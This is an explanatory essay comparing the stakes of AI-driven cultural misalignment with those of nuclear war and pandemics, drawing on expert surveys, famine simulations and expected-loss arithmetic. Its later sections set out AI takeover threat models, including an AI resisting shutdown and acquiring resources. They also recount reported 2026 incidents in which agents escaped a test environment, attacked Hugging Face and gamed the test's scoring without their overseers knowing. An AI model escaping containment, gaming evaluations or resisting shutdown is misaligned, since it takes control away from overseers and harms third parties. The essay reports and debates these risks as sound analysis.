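# How the stakes of cultural misalignment compare with those of nuclear war and pandemics

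## The claim about AI and the two meanings of cultural misalignment

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Over 300 people had signed it on the day of publication, according to Fortune (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories had worked on older dangers, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

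The statement concerns only extinction and gives no probability. It places the three dangers in the same rank of priorities but does not claim that they are equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". Neither text mentions cultural harm. This is weak evidence of what the signatories thought about it, because the Center wanted to make it easier for experts to speak about the most severe risks, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that bias and misinformation were urgent too. The Center's website now carries the sentence under a more exact title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

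Others have since repeated or stretched the claim. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A month later, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a commission of health experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 leading threats to health in this century. It found "extinction potential" in two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, and the journal's editors called the likelihood of both low. The commission also listed naturally occurring pandemics, but did not find extinction potential in them.

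Two further texts widen the concern beyond extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), backed by unions, churches and campaign groups, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger that AI will gradually replace people in the economy, culture and the state until they can no longer influence any of them. Its co-authors include David Krueger, the AI researcher who had first suggested a one-sentence statement.

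Whether cultural misalignment belongs on the same list as nuclear war depends on which of two harms the term refers to. An AI model can be misaligned with the culture of its users, or a culture can be misaligned with the people who live in it. Both meanings rest on the idea of alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues define as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply the word to AI systems and to social systems such as an economy or a culture. Their definition doesn't address morality, so a custom may give most people what they want and still be unjust.

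### Cultural bias of models

Machine-learning researchers usually use "cultural misalignment" to mean cultural bias of models, a mismatch between the values and norms an AI model expresses and those of its users. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "cultural" to mean adherence to norms that depend on context. It sorts users' requests into cultural domains adapted from a UNESCO scheme, ranging from language and festivals to video games.

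In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on behalf of imaginary users in ten countries. In one dilemma, a user's family has found a marriage partner who is educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the user feels no emotional connection. The relatives reply that feelings grow after commitment, and they have already begun making plans. On marriage, the models leaned strongly towards personal choice, and they gave users in India and Nigeria more individualist advice than the study's survey benchmarks for those countries would predict.

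The study is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It has a single author, it uses ten dilemmas, and other language models graded the answers. For the arranged marriage dilemma, the benchmark is a survey item that the study treats as a measure of attitudes to divorce.

It is also somewhat unclear what the right answer would have been. In another of the ten dilemmas, a woman has been married for six months, and her husband, backed by both families, expects her to leave her job. She writes that she does not want to. Advice that matched average opinion in a conservative country might tell her to give way. If alignment depends on what the people involved want, a national average cannot settle whether the model failed her. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, raise a related objection to using nationality, language or religion as a stand-in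 for culture. They argue that this reduces cultures to static stereotypes, and that cultural alignment has meaning only within a particular exchange between a user and a model.

Manners are a clearer example than marriage because native speakers largely agree on what to do. Suppose a taxi driver in Iran offers the ride for free at the end of a trip, saying "Be my guest this time." Under *taarof*, the Persian code of ritual politeness, the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-plays of this kind, and the models often took such offers at face value. In situations that called for taarof, the best model met Iranian expectations 42% of the time, the same rate as non-Iranian volunteers, compared with about 82% for native speakers.

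Those models date from 2024, and the fault could be partly corrected even then. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, went from 37% to 69% when the researchers wrote to it in Persian instead of English, and more training on examples improved a version of Meta's Llama 3. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) describes the same two remedies and an easier one, which is to tell the model which culture to answer for.

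### Misaligned culture

The other meaning comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who use "misaligned culture" for beliefs, practices and media that spread although they no longer serve the people who live with them. It does not depend on whether a model knows the local customs. Ideologies that have driven their followers to suicide or genocide are extreme examples. A more ordinary example is online content that companies have refined, through experiments on users and recommendation algorithms, until people find it hard to stop watching. Such content spreads because it holds attention, and it can keep spreading whether or not it benefits viewers.

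AI may give such patterns new ways to spread. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and companies included these texts in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then lead other companies' models into similar behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, but cite the case as an early sign of a cultural pattern that persists because machines reproduce it easily, whereas older patterns needed people to pass them on.

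The two harms could differ greatly in size. A biased answer goes to one person, who can ignore it or ask a relative, and the developer can retrain the model. These separate mistakes may still add up to considerable harm, since hundreds of millions of people, by Jeripity Venkata's account, now consult these systems about personal decisions. Misaligned culture changes the conditions in which everyone makes decisions, including the schools, media and public debate through which a society would otherwise notice that something had gone wrong. In the past, a culture that ruined its own people tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit. They believe that the loss of human influence over culture, the economy and the state together could end in an existential catastrophe, a claim nobody has made about biased answers.

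Fixing one kind of misalignment would not fix the other. A model with a perfect command of taarof might write more addictive serials for Iranian viewers than a clumsy model could. A model that follows foreign etiquette may do little damage in a society whose institutions work well. The two harms overlap when biased advice becomes so common that it changes the norms of the society that receives it, a prospect that Jeripity Venkata calls cultural homogenisation.

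The evidence also differs in kind. Experimenters can measure a model's cultural bias now, whereas the catastrophic form of misaligned culture is a forecast based on an argument. A model's score on a test of Persian etiquette is very weak evidence for or against that forecast.

### Risk, loss and priority

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The term has no sharp boundary, so some researchers set a minimum number of deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under the second part of this definition, a tyranny that people could never remove would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died in establishing it. Misaligned culture could therefore be an existential risk and still fall outside the 2023 statement, whose signatories named only extinction. Cultural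 bias in models does not obviously count as either kind of risk unless it grows into something larger.

To compare a rare disaster with a common one, analysts often use expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

expected loss = probability × size of the harm

A 1% chance of a war that would kill 100 million people has an expected loss of one million deaths, the same as a disaster that is certain to kill one million. Expected loss alone does not make a problem a priority, because further effort can achieve nothing even against an enormous danger. People who set priorities therefore commonly use three criteria together: scale (how large a problem is), neglectedness (how little anyone is doing about it), and tractability (how far extra work would reduce it).

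### The trouble with a common measure

Multiplication requires a unit of harm, which is usually deaths for nuclear war and pandemics, and lost years of healthy life for illness more generally. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* explains that the Lancet commission modelled the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) that each threat would take through illness, disability or premature death, and included only threats that offered some opportunity for intervention. Before publication, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the commission expected each threat to take more than a billion life-years over 75 years.

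Social conditions can pass this test. The full list in Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* includes income inequality, low educational attainment and poor mental health, all of which shorten or impair lives, but it includes no cultural harm. A measure of health registers a change in culture only to the extent that the change makes people ill or kills them. It would register no harm if a generation gave up its parents' values on a chatbot's advice and stayed in good health. The omission therefore doesn't show that the commission weighed cultural harm and found it minor.

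Kulveit and colleagues describe a future they call relative disempowerment, in which the economy grows fast, people may live no worse than they do today, and human-made art may flourish, but humans lose control over where society is going. This need not cause any additional deaths or DALYs. They still regard it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to ends of its own choosing. To compare that loss with a pandemic, someone has to decide how many years of life autonomy is worth, and no survey or disease model can determine that.

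It is also harder to tell whether a cultural change has harmed people, whereas people rarely dispute that a pandemic leaves its victims worse off. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past societies. People who grow up after a cultural change may approve of it because it shaped their values. Their approval might mean that the change did no harm, or that it harmed their judgement too, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

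There are four views of how these risks compare. Those who put extinction risks first argue that a society that survives can still correct its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a culture that has stopped serving people can be part of an equally serious catastrophe, because people may lose their influence permanently. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the values that guide the future may matter more than raising the odds that humanity survives. Other critics reject the ranking itself, arguing that people are suffering cultural harm now and deserve attention whatever the odds of extinction.

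## How deadly and how likely nuclear war and pandemics are

Estimates of how deadly pandemics are can draw on records of deaths in past pandemics. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill come mostly from computer simulations, and estimates of how likely one is come from the judgement of experts and forecasters.

### Deaths in a nuclear war

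Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, but in the largest estimates, most deaths come from hunger, much of it in countries that took no part in the war. Bombs that hit cities would start huge fires, and the most intense could lift soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds and rain. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Land would cool, rainfall would drop and harvests would fail. Scientists have called this a nuclear winter since the 1980s.

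In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery scientists estimated how many people could starve after a nuclear war. They simulated wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They used a climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, then fed these into one model of the main staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and another of ocean fisheries. Using national food statistics, they calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. They also assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could on 1,911 kilocalories a day, and that everyone else would get no food and die.

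On these assumptions, a war in which India and Pakistan used 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each would kill 127 million people directly, and about 2.1 billion more would starve. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.) A war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400 such weapons, would kill 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through famine, out of a world population of 6.7 billion in the team's 2010 data. In the worst years of that scenario, farmland would be almost 15°C colder and crops would yield about 90% fewer calories. Even the smallest case, 100 bombs of Hiroshima's size, would leave 255 million people without food.

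The famine totals depend heavily on what the survivors do. The team also calculated that there would be enough food for everyone after an India–Pakistan war, even one that produced more soot than the war with 2.1 billion deaths, if people ate all the crops now grown for livestock, wasted no food at home and shared what there was equally across the world. Most of those 2.1 billion deaths would therefore come from closed borders and unequal distribution, which a simulation of crops cannot predict. After the war between the United States and Russia, sharing could not prevent mass starvation, because the world's food supply would fall by more than three-quarters.

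Other simplifications could make the totals too high or too low. The team left out emergency measures such as greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer.

### Doubts about the soot

The famine figures also depend on a great deal of soot reaching the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner 2018) simulated the fires after a regional war in detail and found only limited, short-lived changes in global temperature, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

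Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the subject, but their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), doesn't settle the dispute. The committee ran no simulations, did not cover radioactive fallout and gave no death toll of its own. It concluded that uncertainty grows at every step from detonation to failed harvest, and that the steps involving fire and human behaviour are among the least understood. According to the report, published estimates of the same war's climate effect differ largely because researchers disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

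The two atomic bombings show how much the size of the fire depends on local conditions. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area of the fire in Hiroshima, possibly because there was less to burn and because hills shielded parts of the city from the heat. The Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 provide some evidence of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The committee estimated that about 28% of the smoke particles from those fires did, with a margin of error of 27 percentage points.

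The smoke's composition also affects how high it rises and how long it lasts. Black carbon absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and makes the smoke rise further. In one simulation of the Australian fires, smoke with only about 2.5% black carbon rose as satellites had observed. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which would make the smoke rise too high and last too long. But nobody knows how much black carbon a burning modern city would produce.

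The committee also doubted that wars would be as large as some earlier studies assumed. It thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, to keep some weapons in reserve. The largest of the committee's four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the famine simulation with 5 billion deaths. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at the report's launch that only the larger exchanges would be likely to send particles into the stratosphere with global effects. Whether smaller wars did so would depend on the circumstances.

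Most of these points suggest that the highest famine estimates are too high, especially for a regional war. One suggests the opposite, because existing simulations omit some chemical reactions on smoke particles that could destroy more of the ozone layer. The figure of 5 billion is best read as a serious possibility under severe assumptions. Direct deaths do not depend on soot, so a war that destroyed many large cities could kill hundreds of millions of people even if the climate barely changed.

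### The probability of a nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk. The participants were 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier forecasting contests were unusually accurate. They estimated how likely a nuclear catastrophe was before 2045, defined as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. They spent a median of nine hours on the two rounds of questions and explained their answers in writing.

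The median probability estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% in a separate sample of 401 members of the US public. An article on the survey, which Harvard's Belfer Center presented at a seminar as *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters.

Estimates varied widely within both groups. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 1% and 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters between 0.15% and 2.3%. Participants with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates stressed that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that most leaders want to survive. Some also doubted that a war would kill 10 million people unless the two sides attacked major cities.

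Participants considered Russia and NATO the most likely source of a catastrophe, but they gave substantial weight to every other rivalry in the survey, including those between China and the United States and between India and Pakistan. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. These answers date from 2024, so they don't reflect later events.

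Experts had estimated the risk before. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists, the median estimate for the probability of a nuclear attack of any size within ten years was 20%. No attack occurred, but this does not show that they were wrong, because a 20% probability of an attack means an 80% probability of none. In 2015, a poll of 50 security experts put the probability of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War at nearly 7% within about 15 to 25 years (later accounts differ on the period). None of these groups treated the risk of a large nuclear war as negligible, but their questions were too different for the answers to show a trend.

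### A worked expected loss

Multiplying the experts' 5% probability by 10 million deaths gives an expected loss of 500,000 deaths. This is a lower bound because the 5% covers every war that kills more than 10 million people, including wars that would kill billions.

A fuller estimate has to divide the 5% between a typical catastrophe and the worst case. The survey doesn't give this split, so the one here is an illustrative assumption. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a war that kills 50 million people and a 1% chance of a war between the United States and Russia that kills 5 billion, most of them through hunger. The 50 million is close to the 52 million direct deaths, not counting famine, in the famine team's simulation of 250 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities.

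Typical war: 4% × 50 million = 2 million deaths

Worst case: 1% × 5 billion = 50 million deaths

Total expected loss by 2045: 52 million deaths

The worst case has a fifth of the probability but accounts for about 96% of the expected loss. Dividing the superforecasters' 1% in the same proportions gives an expected loss of 10.4 million deaths, again with about 96% from the worst case.

This result holds under some large changes to the assumptions, but not all. If the worst case had a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, and the typical war's probability rose by the difference, the worst case would still account for about two-thirds of 7.5 million expected deaths. If its probability stayed at 1% but there were no nuclear winter, it would kill only the 360 million people who died directly from the bombs, and its share would be about 64%. Both changes together would reduce its share to 13%. A reader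 who doubts both the soot estimates and the likelihood of an all-out war has good reason to worry more about smaller wars.

The calculation also shows why it is hard to set a benchmark for other harms. Reasonable people can accept the same survey and still disagree about the expected loss by a factor of ten or more, because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about a war that has never happened.

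### Deaths and probabilities for pandemics

Pandemics have already passed the nuclear survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. In 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (likely range 13.3 million to 16.6 million). Excess deaths are those above the number expected without the pandemic, so they include deaths from undiagnosed infections and deaths that happened because hospitals were full. Governments had reported only about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for the same two years.

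The influenza pandemic of 1918 was worse. Estimates of its death toll range from about 17 million to 100 million. The most familiar figure is 50 million, which was just under 3% of the world's roughly 1.8 billion people. A disease that killed the same share of today's population would kill more than 200 million. That number illustrates scale and is not a forecast, since doctors in 1918 had no influenza vaccine and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed.

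Researchers can estimate the risk of epidemics statistically from a long historical record, which nuclear war lacks. In a 2021 paper, Marco Marani of the University of Padua and his colleagues analyzed epidemics from the past four centuries and found that their number falls slowly as severity increases. An epidemic far worse than any in living memory is therefore more likely than it would be if severity followed a bell curve. Their results imply that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu occurs once every few centuries. They also estimated that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, as diseases pass more often from animals to people.

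As with nuclear war, average deaths from pandemics over a few quiet decades would underestimate the expected loss, because a single outbreak could kill more people than all the others combined.

History is a poor guide to epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. A 2025 study that shares several authors with the nuclear survey collected forecasts of this danger from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that it already had.

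The specialists thought safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4% a year if companies restricted access to their most capable models and prevented misuse, and if governments required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. The threshold in this study is a hundredth of the one in the nuclear survey, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

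### Extinction and the 2022 forecasts

To compare the dangers on one scale, forecasters have to answer the same question about each of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the two surveys of nuclear and biological risk, asked 169 people to do this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. A catastrophe in the tournament was an event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, about 800 million people. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The medians for the period up to 2100 were:

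| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Participants made the AI forecasts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the forecasts show what informed people believed then and can't support a current estimate. The nuclear forecasts are less outdated, but the expert median came from only 12 specialists.

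They also fit badly with the later survey. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later the median superforecaster gave only a 1% chance to a nuclear war with 10 million deaths by 2045, although this much smaller disaster ought to be more likely. The groups and deadlines differed, which may explain part of the mismatch, but it is still a reason not to read much into a gap of one or two percentage points.

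The gap between experts and superforecasters is larger and appears in every row. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The gap is therefore unlikely to exist only because one group lacked information that the other could supply.

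In the 2024 survey, experts and superforecasters seem to differ mainly on how likely an event that could lead to nuclear catastrophe is, and much less on what would follow. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' general views on deterrence. Both groups' medians also implied that the risk of catastrophe would triple if a country launched nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack. But the median expert put the probability of such a launch by 2030 at 1.3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. Experts gave a war between Russia and the United States a probability of 5% and superforecasters gave it 1.8%, while both groups' answers implied that such a war would roughly triple the risk.

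There are plausible reasons for this. Superforecasters usually start with how often something has happened before, and there have been no nuclear attacks since 1945. Specialists know of particular ways a crisis could get out of control, which makes it easier for them to imagine one. People who already fear a danger may also be more likely to make a career of studying it. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and it is hard to know how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2100. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which describes a pilot study of both groups, treats the size of their disagreement as a rough guide to the uncertainty. This seems wiser than choosing one group because its estimate is more convenient.

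The two groups are closer to agreement on extinction than the ratios in the table suggest, because both consider it unlikely. The higher of their medians is about 0.6% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. The famine simulations are consistent with human survival. In the worst of them, more than a billion people still have food at the end of the second year, and Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most countries. The Lancet commission's finding of "extinction potential" in nuclear conflict doesn't contradict these low estimates, since extinction can be possible but very improbable.

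A war or pandemic that left a few hundred million survivors would also be an existential catastrophe if they could never rebuild what they had lost. The extinction forecasts leave out this possibility, so they may understate the existential risk from both.

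## The view that extinction risks come first

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control of the resources and institutions that people depend on, and people would be unable to stop them. Those who put extinction risks first think this danger belongs beside nuclear war and pandemics, and that cultural misalignment belongs well below all three. The part about culture often goes unstated, as it does in the 2023 statement on extinction. Put as strongly as possible, the case has four premises:

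1. AI systems may become able to overpower people.
2. Their goals may not match human goals.
3. People could not undo the loss of control.
4. People can still correct a culture that has gone wrong.

### The argument from AI takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see no reason for progress in AI to stop at human ability. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI could also speed up its own development, because a system that did AI research well could help to build a better successor. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe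 and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how far automation would go, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

The worry about goals comes from how developers make these systems. They train a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers, until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot reliably read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the goals developers specify in training may stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal could have a reason to acquire them and to stop people switching it off, even if it hated no one. People may also give power to AI without a struggle. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI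 could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger points out that people already delegate to AI decisions about whom to kill in war.

Recovery from a takeover would be harder than recovery from most disasters. The survivors of a nuclear war could try to rebuild, but any survivors of a takeover would face systems that could anticipate and block their attempts to regain control. Supporters think even a small probability of a takeover deserves a great deal of effort because the loss would extend to every later generation.

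A harmful cultural change seems different because the people it harms are still alive and have some power. If AI companions made teenagers lonelier, parents could complain, schools could change their rules and legislators could restrict the product. This might take twenty years, and many people would suffer in the meantime, but a later generation could still live better.

The comparison depends on the premise that societies can recover from harmful cultural change. If the other three premises are true, AI takeover belongs beside nuclear war, but they do not establish that misaligned culture ranks lower, because people might be unable to reverse that either. Supporters of the view can cite surveys and incidents on the danger of takeover. Whether societies can recover is a question about history and institutions, and AI researchers have no special expertise in it.

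### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

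AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. This is the latest round, but respondents answered before any of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

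The question sets no deadline, does not specify how the disaster would happen, and combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who feared the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore have given the same answer as one who feared a sudden takeover. The median of 10% suggests that many researchers think AI could be catastrophic, but it does not support ranking takeover above misaligned culture.

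Respondents to the AI Impacts survey worried more often about AI's effect on public debate than about AI takeover. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers do not refute the view that extinction risks come first, because people can reasonably worry more about a likely harm than about an unlikely one that would be far worse. But they are in tension with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat.

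The Forecasting Research Institute asks a narrower question, with deadlines. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe much as the 2022 tournament did, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports the panel's medians from spring 2026. The table shows them beside the medians from AI Impacts.

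| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
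| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity | 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |

These forecasters think the risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

The new AI figures for 2100 are somewhat lower than the 8% and 4% that experts and superforecasters gave for nuclear weapons in 2022, but they are of the same order of magnitude. The two sets of estimates come from different panels and years. A tenth of today's 8.3 billion people is 830 million, so a 5% probability means at least 41.5 million expected deaths, and 2.4% means about 20 million. These figures reasonably support putting AI beside nuclear war. The comparison understates the danger of AI if a takeover would be more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone, as the experts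 in 2022 believed.

A broader definition of catastrophe makes the ranking less clear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. When they named their top three concerns, 21.6% included the loss of "consensus reality", a shared sense of what is true, and the same percentage included dangerous AI capabilities.

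Some researchers give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in September 2026 that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

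People sometimes repeat such estimates in a stronger form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

### The incidents of 2026

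In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack at the time, according to Insider.gr, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

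These incidents make it more plausible that AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend. The agents broke limits that people had set, and they worked together to do it. A leading company also failed to contain systems far weaker than those Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity. The agents mainly seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it, which is more like cheating in an exam than seizing power. Breaking into one company's computers is also far easier than defeating governments that can cut off electricity and arrest people. The incidents offer no evidence about whether a loss of control would be permanent, because people discovered the attack and were able to investigate it.

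### AI as a normal technology

Critics of the takeover argument doubt that an AI that succeeds against computers would also succeed in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could produce a working pathogen, because biological work depends on many conditions and usually fails if one is wrong. Soares and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project reply that an AI might trick people into doing the physical work or use an automated laboratory. Either would give the AI a way to do the work, but Xing's point is that such work often fails even when skilled people do it.

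Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Those technologies took decades to change the world because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. They also argue that a system that does brilliantly in tests may still have little power if people restrict what it can reach, monitor what it does and keep the means to stop it, so safety does not depend on giving every system perfect goals.

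Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, slower harms such as inequality, the erosion of social trust and the pollution of public information matter more. Their view therefore implies both a lower probability of takeover and a higher priority for harms that resemble misaligned culture.

Supporters of the takeover argument can reply that the attack in July began inside a laboratory. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals gives little protection if a system escapes before they buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was limited and that engineers learned from it, as they have learned from crashes and explosions for two centuries. The central disagreement is whether the first really serious failure of control would leave people able to try again. The incidents so far have been too small to settle this.

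### Numbers without a track record

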